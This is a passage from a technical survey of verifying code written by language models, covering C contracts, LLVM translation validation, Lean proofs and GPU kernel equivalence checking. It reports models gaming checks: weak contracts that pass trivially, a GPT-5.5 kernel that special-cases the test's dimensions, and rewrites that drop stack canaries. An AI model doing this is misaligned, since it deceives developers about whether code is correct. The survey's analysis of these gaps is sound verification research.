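        *result = INT_MAX;
    else
        *result = x + y;
}
```

The `requires` clauses are the precondition. Neither number may be negative, and `result` must point to memory that the function can safely write. The `assigns` clause lists the only memory the function may change. The `ensures` clauses are the postcondition, in which `==>` means "implies". Contract arithmetic uses mathematical integers, so `x + y` can exceed `INT_MAX` in a contract, although the same expression would overflow in the C code.

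The `assigns` clause matters most to callers. When the verifier checks a function that calls `add_saturating`, it uses the contract and ignores the body. It must prove the precondition at the call, and may then assume that the postcondition holds and that everything except `*result` has kept its old value.

### From the contract to proof obligations

Frama-C, whose Eva plugin appeared in the first section, also has a plugin called WP, for "weakest precondition". WP works backwards from the postcondition. After the assignment `*result = x + y`, a condition on `*result` holds exactly when the same condition holds beforehand with `x + y` in its place. For an `if`, WP treats each branch separately and may assume that branch's condition. The `else` branch above gives this proof obligation:

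If x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x ≤ INT_MAX − y, then

- x + y ≤ INT_MAX ⇒ x + y = x + y, and
- x + y > INT_MAX ⇒ x + y = INT_MAX.

The first line is trivially true. The second is true because the branch condition rules out `x + y > INT_MAX`. In the other branch the sum is always too large, and the function stores `INT_MAX`, as the contract requires. Such obligations are known as goals in Frama-C, which passes them to automatic solvers such as Alt-Ergo and Z3. The function counts as verified only if the solvers prove every goal.

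Another plugin, RTE, adds goals that rule out runtime errors. For this function, they require `result` to be a valid pointer at each write, and both `INT_MAX - y` and `x + y` to fit in an `int`. All these goals follow from the precondition and the branch conditions.

A naive version adds first and checks afterwards:

```c
int sum = x + y;
*result = (sum < 0) ? INT_MAX : sum;
```

The programmer expects an oversized sum to wrap around to a negative number. But signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, and a compiler that can tell that x and y are not negative may delete the test. RTE adds this goal for the first line:

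x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 ⇒ x + y ≤ INT_MAX

The goal is false for x = INT_MAX and y = 1, so no sound solver can prove it. The developer can correct the code or strengthen the precondition. With VeCoGen's limit of 1,000 on each input, the sum is at most 2,000 and the goal becomes true.

Proving a contract and proving the absence of runtime errors are separate tasks. A function whose whole body is `*result = 0;` passes all the RTE goals, because it never overflows or misuses memory, but it fails the contract. WP normally proves the contract on the assumption that no runtime error occurs. If the postcondition were just `*result == x + y`, with no upper limit on the inputs, WP alone would accept the body `*result = x + y;`, which can overflow. Guaranteeing correct behaviour therefore requires proving both sets of goals. Of the three code-generation systems discussed next, only VeCoGen reports using both.

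### Human-written contracts

In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) tested model-written versions of three modules from Scania trucks. One warns of low steering fluid, one activates the brake lights, and one switches on a backup for the power steering. The originals are 150 to 400 lines long. A scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds, and the code contains no loops or recursion, which makes it comparatively easy to verify.

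The researchers derived the ACSL contracts by hand from Scania's English-language requirements. One clause requires the module to enable the brake lights in normal operation and in a limited emergency mode, unless the supply voltage is low.

The spec2code framework includes a repair loop, but this experiment did not use it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo each made one attempt at each module with every combination of the contract, the detailed English requirements and a short English summary. This produced 14 programs for each of the three modules, or 42 in total. WP proved every goal for 12 of them. Ten of the 12 were for the power-steering module, which was the smallest, and the other two modules had one each.

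Seven programs, all from GPT-3.5, didn't compile. WP left at least one goal unproved in each of the other 23, though it proved 39 of 40 goals for three of the brake-light programs. It didn't fully prove any of the six programs that the models wrote from the short summary alone. Patil and colleagues think the summaries were too ambiguous.

They also used DiffKemp to compare the generated programs with Scania's originals. It couldn't prove any of them equivalent, including the 12 verified ones. On inspection, one reason was that the original modules did things the contracts didn't mention, and the models had no other information about this behavior. Another was that the generated code updated global variables that the originals didn't have.

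DiffKemp also sorted the five verified GPT-4-turbo programs for the power steering into three groups of equivalent programs. The tool can fail to match programs that behave the same but look very different, so there may be fewer than three distinct behaviours. Patil and colleagues still take the result as a sign that the contract allowed several interpretations. They consider complete specifications rare in industry and leave open whether writing them would take more work than the model saves.

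*VeCoGen*, also from Scania, adds the repair loop. Its 15 contest problems can each be solved with one function without loops, because loops would usually need hand-written invariants. The researchers chose only problems for which an expert could write the contract within three hours. They confirmed that a known correct solution satisfied each contract. A correct solution also satisfies a contract that is far too weak, so a second expert checked that each contract was complete.

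GPT-3.5 first writes ten candidates. If Frama-C verifies none of them, the system picks one that passes the most unit tests and sends it back to the model with the compiler's or verifier's messages. The model then writes ten new versions. This repair step can run up to ten times, so each problem gets at most 110 candidates. The first batch solved nine problems, the first round of repair solved three more, and the third round solved another.

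The model left two problems unsolved. In one, it kept writing loops although the prompt forbade them. GPT-4o solved the other, and Llama 3.1 70B solved all 15, so the failures were due more to an old model than to the method. The problems are too easy to show much about how the approach would work on larger programs.

The contract was more useful for checking the code than for instructing the model. The system still solved 13 problems when the prompt contained only the English description, but it solved eight when the prompt contained only the contract. Keeping two descriptions is also risky because they can disagree. In VeCoGen's addition example, the English text allows inputs up to a million, but the contract allows them only up to 1,000. A proof against that contract doesn't cover an input of 5,000, which a reader of the English text would expect to work.

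### Model-written contracts

In *AutoICE*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had the model write the contract as well as the code. They used 68 small tasks, such as finding the largest element of an array. The original task descriptions state the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in words, so the user has in effect already worked out the contract. A second version of each task describes only what the function should do.

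AutoICE runs a small evolutionary search. The model writes five initial candidates, writing the C code before the contract for each. In every round, the system keeps two of the best candidates and prompts the model to improve others by comparing them in pairs. About half of the new candidates are also revised using Frama-C's report. The search stops when WP proves a candidate or after five rounds. The settings allow about 40 model calls per task on average.

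With Gemini 2.5 Pro, WP proved an average of 90.36% of AutoICE's programs on 56 tasks with detailed descriptions, compared with 85.36% for a plain repair loop with the same budget. For the short descriptions, Luo and colleagues highlight AutoICE's 88.33% with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 65% for the plain loop, but this covers only 12 tasks. On those tasks, Gemini scored 83.33% with AutoICE and 81.67% with the plain loop, so most of the advantage disappeared with a stronger model.

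In the failed candidates that Luo and colleagues examine, the C code is fine but the annotations have problems. The model used nonexistent ACSL notation, omitted the precondition that the array be non-empty, or wrote loop invariants too weak for the solvers to prove the postcondition.

AutoICE scores a candidate only on whether Frama-C can process it and whether WP proves it. It prompts the model to keep the contract consistent with the request, but doesn't score whether the model did so. An overly weak contract can therefore get full marks, and it is often easier to prove. One example is the absolute-value contract in the first section, which `return 0` satisfies.

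The array task has a similar problem. A correct contract requires the result to be at least as large as every element and equal to one of them. If the model leaves out the second condition, a function that always returns `INT_MAX` passes. The 90% figure therefore counts programs that match their own contracts, and some of those contracts may not match the request. The risk of such a mismatch grows if a developer uses the same score as a training reward.

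Models do write contracts this weak. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a function that reads two numbers from a buffer and stores their sum at the address in a pointer called `eaten`. It returns 0 on success and −1 if the input is unusable. A model wrote a contract for it whose postcondition required only that the result be 0 or −1. Frama-C fully proved that the function met this postcondition, but it would also have proved this for a function that only returned −1. The precondition was also too strict, since it ruled out a missing buffer, which the function handles correctly.

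A better contract, from the earlier tool Preguss, allowed the function to change only `*eaten`. Frama-C proved this one in full too, but it still allowed a caller to point `eaten` into the buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 3 and 5, and `eaten` points to the second element. The function copies the 3 over the 5, then adds 3 and 3, and stores 6 when the caller wanted 8. The contract needs another precondition, written with ACSL's `\separated`, that `*eaten` and the buffer don't overlap.

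Zhou and colleagues derive such memory conditions by analysing the code and have the model write the rest of the contract. On 84 functions from real systems, their method got the memory conditions right for 92.9%. The improvement they report implies that the best earlier tool got them right for about a third. Because the method infers contracts from existing code, it can't check whether the code does what someone originally asked for.

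### Bounded checking of model-written systems code

Two systems from 2026 use bounded checkers, which don't need loop invariants, on C code written by language models. A loop bound doesn't weaken the proof of a single call if the code has no loops, as in the Scania modules, but most programs have loops.

In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write C programs for 17 tasks, including bubble sort, Sudoku and a log-file filter. The model also wrote assertions, which are conditions that should hold at particular points in the program. Two bounded checkers, CBMC and ESBMC, then tried to prove each assertion, with a limit of five iterations per loop and 60 seconds per solver. They proved 474 of the 514 assertions outright, and five more by assuming that earlier assertions hold. Of the remaining 35, 14 came from a single program and were false alarms caused by a checker's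 imprecise treatment of some operators. Others timed out.

Many of these programs need more than five iterations, so the model first rewrites each one with smaller constants. The checkers verify this reduced program. Viverra then adds the proved assertions to the original program as English comments, each marked with the bound.

Suppose a sorting program accepts up to 100 numbers but has room for only 64. If the model cuts both limits to five, the reduced program has no memory error, but the original still writes out of bounds at the 65th number. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property can hold for the reduced program and fail for the original. The model performs the reduction, and Viverra doesn't prove that the reduction preserves the relevant behaviour, so anyone who applies the result to the original program has to trust the model.

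The assertions can also be weak. In the published bubble-sort example, the program counts swaps in a local variable, copies the count to `*total_swaps`, and then asserts that the two are equal, which holds even if the count is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the comments help people understand the code. Crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, with or without the verified comments, and completed 400 tasks in total. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

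But the researchers built each question around a verified assertion, so the comments largely gave away the answers. The study shows that people can use such comments, but the researchers didn't test whether people would notice a bug. Wu and colleagues warn that partial specifications may mislead users into thinking the whole program is correct.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies bounded checking to larger existing programs. One is VibeOS, an operating system with about 15,000 lines of C, written with substantial help from language models. The paper's system, BMC-Agent, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to propose a contract for each function. CBMC then checks each function separately, using contracts in place of many of the functions it calls.

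In one example, a helper reads four bytes from a pointer without checking how much memory is available. The model first proposes the precondition that the pointer isn't null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable. None of the known callers can produce that case, so the model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and CBMC proves the helper safe.

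This kind of repair is risky because a strong enough precondition can make any counterexample disappear, including one that shows a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check whether a known caller could violate the new precondition. In the VibeOS run, it rejected 95 proposed changes over 611 rounds of refinement. The check covers only callers in the code it analyses, so other software could still call the helper with a buffer that is too short.

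BMC-Agent analysed 600 VibeOS functions and reported 43 possible bugs, of which the researchers confirmed 21. FM-Agent, a rival system that relies on a language model's reasoning where BMC-Agent uses a solver, reported 120 and had 20 confirmed. Nearly all the bugs BMC-Agent found were numerical errors or bad memory accesses, such as a program loader that writes past the end of its target memory. Six of the bugs FM-Agent found, but none of BMC-Agent's, were violations of a function's intended behaviour, including a sound driver that reports success after a transfer has failed.

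BMC-Agent can also return a clean verdict on a function, which holds only up to the loop bound and under the inferred contract. The model selects which optional checks to run on each function. If it leaves off the integer overflow check, a clean verdict doesn't rule out an overflow even within those limits.

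## Compiler code rewritten by a model and compared with the original

When a language model rewrites existing code to make it faster, the verifier can use translation validation to check the new code against the old, as Heimdall did with its C originals. Using the old code as the reference program avoids much of the difficulty of writing a complete contract.

Much of the work on such rewrites uses LLVM's intermediate representation, or IR. A compiler built on LLVM translates C, C++, Rust or Swift into IR, optimises the IR, and then turns it into machine code for a particular processor. IR looks like assembly language, but every value has a type and each register gets its value from a single instruction. Here are two small functions in IR:

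```llvm
define i8 @old(i8 %x) {
  %d = mul i8 %x, 2
  %r = udiv i8 %d, 2
  ret i8 %r
}

define i8 @new(i8 %x) {
  ret i8 %x
}
```

`i8` is an 8-bit integer type, and `udiv` divides unsigned numbers. The old function doubles x and then halves the result. The new function, a proposed optimisation, returns x unchanged.

### When a rewrite is correct

Unsigned 8-bit numbers run from 0 to 255, and `mul` wraps around when the product is too large. For x = 200, the product 400 becomes 400 − 256 = 144, and the old function returns half of that, 72. The new function returns 200, so the rewrite is wrong. It fails for every x from 128 upwards, half of all inputs, but a test using only small numbers would miss the error.

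A model might replace a function that doubles a signed 8-bit number x and then halves the result with one that simply returns x. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127. If they wrap around, x = 100 doubles to −56, and halving that gives −28, so the rewrite is wrong. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, and a compiler can record this in IR by marking the multiplication `nsw`, for "no signed wrap". The old function then has no defined result for x = 100, so the new one may return any value. For x from −64 to 63, nothing overflows and both functions return x. The rewrite is therefore correct with the `nsw` mark and signed division.

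A rewrite therefore only has to *refine* the original program, meaning that on every input it shows only behaviours that the original allowed. This condition is weaker than equality. For LLVM, its exact definition depends on two kinds of undefined behaviour, immediate and deferred. Division by zero is immediate, and once it happens the program may do anything. Overflow in an `nsw` multiplication is deferred. It produces *poison*, a marker for a meaningless result, which spreads through later arithmetic and becomes immediate undefined behaviour only if the program uses it in certain ways, such as to decide a branch. This delay lets a compiler move a calculation that might overflow out of a loop without making the whole program undefined.

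Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by what the old function does on a given input:

- If it has immediate undefined behaviour, the new function may do anything.
- If it returns poison, the new function may return poison or any value, but must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
- If it returns an ordinary value, the new function must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behaviour.

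Refinement works in one direction only. *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr's introduction to the main verifier for LLVM IR, compares a plain 16-bit division with a version that returns 8888 when the divisor is zero. A compiler may replace the plain division with the other version, because division by zero had no defined result, but it may not do the reverse, because the program would lose a result it used to have. Similarly, a compiler can't replace x with the signed double-and-halve function, because that would introduce poison at x = 100.

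### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

Alive2 translates an old and a new version of a function into logical formulas. It represents each register by two formulas, one for the value and one for whether the value is poison (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Alive2*). It also tracks memory and whether the function has triggered immediate undefined behaviour.

In the signed example, the old function's result is poison exactly when 2x lies outside the range −128 to 127. Otherwise its value is 2x divided by 2. The new function's value is x, and it isn't poison as long as x isn't. An automatic solver then looks for an x that satisfies

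¬poison_old(x) ∧ (poison_new(x) ∨ value_old(x) ≠ value_new(x)).

The unsigned version has 128 solutions, including 200. The signed version has none, so the rewrite is correct for all 256 inputs.

Alive2 also has to account for the possibility that x itself is a meaningless value. Besides poison, LLVM has an older kind called `undef`, which can differ each time the program reads it. If x is `undef`, x + x can be odd because the two reads may give different numbers, but x × 2 is always even. Replacing x × 2 with x + x therefore isn't a refinement, even though the two are equal for ordinary numbers. LLVM has since deprecated `undef`.

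Alive2 may report that the rewrite "seems to be correct", or it may give a counterexample with the inputs and intermediate values. The check is inconclusive if the solver runs out of time or memory, or if the code uses a feature that Alive2 doesn't support.

The word "seems" is justified, especially for loops, because Alive2 is a bounded checker. When Lopes and Regehr wrote their introduction to it, it unrolled each loop only once. Even for code without loops, it assumes that an argument is either entirely `undef` or not `undef` at all, although LLVM allows individual bits to be `undef`. Lopes and colleagues think this assumption will hide few bugs. They built the tool for compiler developers, who soon stop using a checker that raises false alarms, so they aimed for no false alarms and accepted some missed errors. Someone checking code from an untrusted model would rather accept false alarms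 than miss errors.

Timeouts are common with floating-point arithmetic, division of wide integers and complicated memory operations. Pointers are a particular problem because, without further information, each read or write might touch any live object, and the solver has to consider every possibility (Lee, Kim and colleagues, *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*). More time often doesn't help. According to Liao and colleagues, raising the limit from one minute to five in the original evaluation of Alive2 gave less than 5% more results.

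Alive2 also depends on a correct definition of what IR means. When Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own unit tests, they found 47 new bugs. Some were ordinary programming mistakes, but others came from the vague English of the LLVM manual. The `select` instruction, which chooses between two values, had at least five possible meanings when poison was involved. Different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, so LLVM miscompiled real programs. The work on Alive2 led to eight corrections to the manual. Until developers agree on what an instruction means, a proof about it may not match what the compiler does.

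### GPT-4's vectorised loops

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, were early to combine Alive2 with a language model. They used GPT-4 to *vectorise* loops, which means rewriting them to process several array elements with each instruction. Their target was AVX2, a set of instructions on x86 processors whose 256-bit registers hold eight 32-bit integers. Compilers vectorise many loops automatically, but they leave a loop alone when they can't establish that the change is safe. GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler all gave up on this one:

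```c
for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
    a[i] = a[i] * c[i];
    b[i] = b[i] + a[i + 1] * d[i];
}
```

Each iteration reads `a[i + 1]`, which the next iteration overwrites. The loop can still be vectorised if the new code loads the old values of `a[i + 1]` through `a[i + 8]` before it stores any new ones. GPT-4 wrote a version that does this, and it ran about twice as fast as the output of Intel's compiler and seven to eight times as fast as that of Clang and GCC.

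The full experiment covered 149 loops from a standard test suite for vectorising compilers, and the model made up to 100 attempts at rewriting each one. The researchers ran each attempt on random arrays and compared its output with that of the original loop. For 125 loops, at least one attempt passed. They then checked these 125 loops with Alive2 in three stages, with only the undecided loops going on to the next stage.

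| Check | Loops checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2 after unrolling the C source | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2 on one array element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

The second Alive2 stage simplified the solver's formula. One pass of a vectorised loop does the work of eight ordinary iterations, so the researchers wrote out those eight iterations in C and removed the loop tests between them. The last stage applied only to loops whose iterations don't depend on one another, and few of the remaining loops qualified.

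Alive2 proved rewrites correct for 57 of the 149 loops (38%). The share of individual attempts would differ, since GPT-4 had many tries at the harder loops. Alive2 also refuted 37 of the 125 rewrites that had passed the tests (nearly 30%).

One of the 37 comes from a loop that reads from array `b` when the current element of `b` is positive, and from array `c` otherwise. GPT-4's version always loads eight elements from each array and then picks the ones it needs. That gives the right output when both arrays are fully readable. But if every element of `b` is positive, the original never reads `c`, so a caller could safely pass a `c` that is too short, and the new version would read past its end. A test that allocates all its arrays at full length can't reveal this.

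The 57 proofs also rest on strong assumptions, including that the arrays don't overlap. Suppose a loop sets `a[i] = b[i] + 1`, and `b` starts one element before `a` in memory. Each iteration then reads the value that the previous one wrote, so a version that loads eight values at once gives a different answer. The researchers had to exclude such cases because otherwise Alive2 would reject even ordinary vectorisations.

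The verification also assumed that the number of iterations is a multiple of the vector width, usually eight. One verified example multiplies successive elements of `b` by 2, 4, 6 and so on, and stores the results in `a`. GPT-4's first attempt used the same multiplier for all eight elements in a group and failed the tests. Its second attempt passed, and Alive2 proved it correct. But the published code handles only full groups of eight. With n = 10, it leaves the last two elements of `a` unchanged. The proof is valid under its assumption, but replacing the original with this function would introduce a bug.

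Finally, the check covers only one pass of the vectorised loop. In the same example, the correct code adds 16 to each multiplier after every group. If GPT-4 had written 14, the error would begin with the ninth result, after the pass that Alive2 checks, so Alive2 would accept the code. Tests on longer arrays would catch this mistake, so they remain useful alongside a proof.

A newer model would probably write more correct versions than this version of GPT-4 did. But these assumptions would remain, because they come from how the researchers set up the check.

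### Assembly code judged by tests

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to rewrite x86 assembly and relies on tests alone to check the results. The model receives a C program and the assembly that GCC produces for it at its highest standard optimisation level, then generates a version intended to run faster. The programs are competition entries that average about 130 lines of assembly and often contain loops. Earlier systems that proved such rewrites correct could handle only very short programs without loops, and existing equivalence checkers couldn't handle the control flow in these programs.

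SuperCoder is a version of the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained by reinforcement learning on 7,872 programs. On 200 other programs, training raised the share of rewrites that passed all their tests from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup over GCC from 1.10 to 1.46 times. When a rewrite failed or was slower, the researchers counted the speedup as 1, since a user could keep GCC's version. The model still depends heavily on the compiler. When given only the C source, it produced nothing that would assemble.

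A pass rate of 95% means that 190 of the 200 rewrites gave the expected output on about nine test inputs each. It doesn't mean that those 190 are equivalent to the originals, or that a rewrite will be right on 95% of inputs. Wei and colleagues point out that the tests run 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in the evaluation programs. This coverage makes missed errors less likely, but the faulty unsigned rewrite of the double-and-halve function passes a test with x = 5, even though that single test covers every line of the function.

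A large share of GPT-4's vectorised loops that passed their tests were wrong, but that share doesn't carry over to SuperCoder, which had a different task and different tests. Nobody has measured how many of the 190 are equivalent to the originals. SuperCoder's training is a reason for caution, because the reward was zero if any test failed and otherwise equal to the speedup. An incorrect program that passed all nine tests would receive a higher reward than a slower, correct one. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a verifier's results to guide this kind of training.

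Tests can also miss the loss of a safety feature. GCC's output often includes a *stack canary*, a value stored next to a function's local data. The program checks this value before the function returns and stops if a buffer overrun has changed it. Wei and colleagues found that about a quarter of the successful rewrites by Claude Opus 4, another model in their comparison, removed canary checks. Removing them saves a few instructions, and no test fails unless an input overruns a buffer.

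A proof of refinement wouldn't necessarily prevent the loss of the canary check either. The check matters only after the program has written out of bounds, which is undefined behaviour in C. If the C program is the reference, the new assembly may therefore do anything from then on, including continuing without a check. A verifier could reject the rewrite for this only if it compared the two assembly programs directly and treated the canary check as behaviour to preserve.

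### Machine-checked proofs from a model

A language model can sometimes supply the proof when Alive2 runs out of time. Trivet, a system built by Liao and colleagues, has GPT-5.5 write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks every proof. The old and new functions come from rewrites proposed for LLVM, or from variants that the researchers derived from those rewrites; the model doesn't write the optimisations.

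Trivet first generates the theorem and a proof outline without using the model. The outline splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise. For the signed double-and-halve rewrite, one case is where 2x overflows. The old function then returns poison, so the new one may return anything, and a ready-made lemma proves the case. In the remaining case, 2x does not overflow, and the model has to prove that 2x divided by 2 equals x. If Lean rejects the attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again. At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for possible counterexamples and uses Lean to check those as well.

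A Lean proof can treat integer width as a variable, so one proof can cover 8, 32 and 64 bits, while Alive2 must check each width separately. Lean can also handle loops by induction. In one example, the old code divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new code computes n / (a × b) directly. The model supplies the invariant that the number of subtractions so far plus the number still to come equals n / (a × b), and proves that each iteration preserves it, which covers any number of iterations.

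Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 148 rewrites, 74 correct and 74 incorrect. It proved all the correct ones and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 correct rewrites that had a fixed width and no loops, and ran out of time on the other ten, even with two hours for each. The researchers chose half of those 30 to be difficult for Alive2, so the ten failures are weak evidence of how often it fails in practice. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per rewrite, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

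Without the outline, GPT-5.5 proved 47 of the 60 correct rewrites that had no loops, at an average cost of $13.23. With it, the model proved all 60, and the same 47 cost $1.47 each.

The one undecided rewrite replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. The rewrite is wrong when n = 0 and x is poison, because the original loop never runs and the function returns 0, while the new version multiplies by x and returns poison. The model used up its attempts without finding this counterexample. It couldn't get the rewrite accepted either, since no valid proof exists, so the result was inconclusive rather than a missed error.

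Trivet accepts a proof only if the model has left no gaps, added no axioms, and made no changes to the theorem or the two functions. The model is therefore outside the trusted base, which includes Lean's kernel, the Lean definition of LLVM's instructions, and the program that turns the two functions into a theorem.

The present version of Trivet handles only integer instructions, not memory access or floating-point arithmetic, and it supports only simple loops that the new code eliminates. GPT-4's vectorised loops read and write arrays and are still loops after the rewrite, so Trivet can't yet settle the 31 that Alive2 left undecided.

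### Checks while the program runs

When no tool can prove a rewrite correct in advance, a compiler can add checks that run with the program. Chain of Verification, a framework presented in 2026, uses this approach on loops that a language model has vectorised. It first discards code that has syntax errors or fails tests, then tries to prove the rest correct with tools such as Alive2. If a proof attempt is inconclusive, the framework can still use the new code with a runtime check.

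The simplest check of this kind would run the old loop on the same data and compare the results. It would cover whatever array lengths and overlaps occur, so it wouldn't need the assumptions behind the LLM-Vectorizer proofs. But running both loops in sequence takes longer than running the old loop alone, which defeats the purpose of the optimisation. Chain of Verification reduces this overhead by running checks in parallel and in batches.

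The results can be compared only after the new code has run. If the new loop has only computed wrong numbers, the program can discard them and use the old loop's output, provided nothing has acted on the wrong numbers yet. If the loop has written outside its arrays, it may have damaged other data before the comparison, so a compiler that relies on such checks still needs a separate proof of memory safety.

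## GPU kernels: proving equivalence and the absence of data races

GPT-4's vectorised loops process eight numbers with each instruction. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, all executing the same program on different data. Programmers call that program a GPU kernel, a term unrelated to the Linux kernel or the kernel of Lean. GPU kernels do most of the arithmetic in training and running language models, so faster ones save a lot of money, and companies now use language models to write them. A verifier can again compare the new program with a slower reference, but it must also account for the order in which the threads run.

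### Threads, barriers and data races

Here is a small kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's version of C++ for GPUs. It computes softmax, which turns a list of numbers x into positive numbers y that add up to 1. It does this by computing e^x for each number and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

```cuda
__global__ void softmax(float *x, float *y, int N) {
    extern __shared__ float buf[];
    int tid = threadIdx.x;
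    buf[tid] = expf(x[tid]);
    __syncthreads();
    float sum = 0.0f;
    for (int i = 0; i < N; i++)
        sum += buf[i];
    y[tid] = buf[tid] / sum;
}
```

For N = 4, four threads run this code, with `tid` equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each thread stores one exponential in `buf`, an array in *shared memory*, which all threads in the same block can read and write. A block usually has 128 to 1,024 threads, which the hardware handles in groups of 32 called warps. The call to `__syncthreads()` is a *barrier*, which no thread passes until all threads in the block have reached it. Each thread then adds up the four exponentials and divides its own by the total.

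Without the barrier, thread 0 could read `buf[1]` before thread 1 writes to it, and so add leftover data to its sum. This is a *data race*, which occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one writes to it, and the program doesn't determine which access happens first.

Tests often miss races because a given GPU tends to run threads in much the same order every time. The four threads here belong to one warp. If the GPU runs them in step, every write happens before the first read, and the kernel without a barrier passes its tests. A later GPU or compiler may behave differently. A widely cited NVIDIA tutorial relies on synchronisation within a warp that NVIDIA removed after CUDA 9.

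Tests also have to tolerate small numerical differences, because optimised kernels usually add numbers in a different order and so round differently. KernelBench, the best-known benchmark for model-written GPU kernels, accepts absolute errors of up to 0.0001 in single precision. The largest correct output on its softmax problem is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two generated kernels that exploited this tolerance.

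### Model-written kernels that exploit the tests

KernelBench has 250 problems, each with a reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. Its standard tests use random inputs between 0 and 1. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write five kernels for each problem and tested the kernels on three further sets of inputs, made by multiplying the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

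One of the problems is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5's solution checks whether the input has the exact dimensions of the test, 4,096 by 393,216. If it does, the program returns the input unchanged, which is correct for the standard tests because they contain no negative numbers. This solution appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Negative inputs revealed the problem, but testing at other sizes wouldn't have, because the program runs a proper GPU kernel for any other dimensions.

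A verifier that examined only the GPU kernel would also miss this trick, because the kernel is a correct ReLU and the shortcut is in the ordinary code that decides whether to run it. A proof about the kernel is useful only if somebody also checks the calling code or writes it independently of the model.

On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model had a kernel that passed the standard tests and failed the additional ones. Of these problems, 26 were among the 100 that involve a single operation, where shortcuts are easiest. At least one failure came from numerical error rather than a shortcut. A GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The formula is mathematically correct, but it can subtract two nearly equal numbers and lose most of the significant digits. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and reached 0.236 when Zhang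 and colleagues tripled them.

The additional tests also have gaps. A review by two language models and by hand of the 453 kernels that passed every test and still beat PyTorch found four more that exploited the test inputs. The tests also keep input sizes fixed, because tuning a kernel to one size is a legitimate optimisation. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that other benchmarks fix the size too. A kernel meant for general use can therefore pass at the tested size and fail at others. For example, a kernel that skips leftover elements, as GPT-4's vectorised loop does in the previous section, passes if the tested size leaves no remainder.

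*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter tests to a public collection of machine-generated kernels, all of which had passed the checks of the system that produced them. It classified 39.5% of the kernels as broken in ways that no numerical tolerance could account for. This figure depends on what the stricter tests count as broken, though the verifier agreed with KernelBench's own correctness code in 98.5% of cases.

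### Volta on the four-thread softmax

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Like the compiler tools in the previous section, Volta compares an optimised program with a reference program. It reads both kernels in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents. Its results therefore rely on the correctness of the software that turns PTX into machine instructions, but not on that of the compiler that turns CUDA into PTX.

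The softmax kernel above is the reference. The optimised version comes from FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step in language models. This version reads the inputs once, tracking the largest so far and a running sum of exponentials, which it rescales whenever the maximum changes. It then divides e^(x − M) by that sum for each input x, where M is the overall maximum.

Volta executes the reference with the symbols x₀ to x₃ in place of numbers. It runs each thread in turn until the barrier, starting with thread 0. Once all four are waiting there, Volta releases them and runs each one to the end. Throughout, it records which threads have read or written each shared location, and which other threads have not synchronised with them since.

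If the barrier is missing, thread 0 goes straight on to read `buf[1]`. When thread 1 later writes to `buf[1]`, Volta finds that the two threads have not synchronised since the read and reports a race. With the barrier in place, it finds no race and obtains a formula for every output. For thread 0 the formula is

y₀ = e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃).

The optimised kernel gives a longer formula. With M₁ as the maximum of the first two inputs, M₂ of the first three and M₃ of all four, it is

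y₀ = e^(x₀ − M₃) / D, where D = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁)) · e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂)) · e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃).

When Volta multiplies out the brackets, M₁ and M₂ cancel. Every term in the numerator and denominator then contains the factor e^(−M₃), which also cancels and leaves the reference formula. Volta does the same for the other three outputs and reports that the kernels are equivalent.

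To compare formulas in general, Volta moves everything to one side and collects the terms into a sum of the form p₁e^h₁ + p₂e^h₂ + …, where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs and the h's are all different. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero, so Volta only needs to check the coefficients. Z3, a general-purpose solver, gave no answer on three FlashAttention kernels, even when given the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y).

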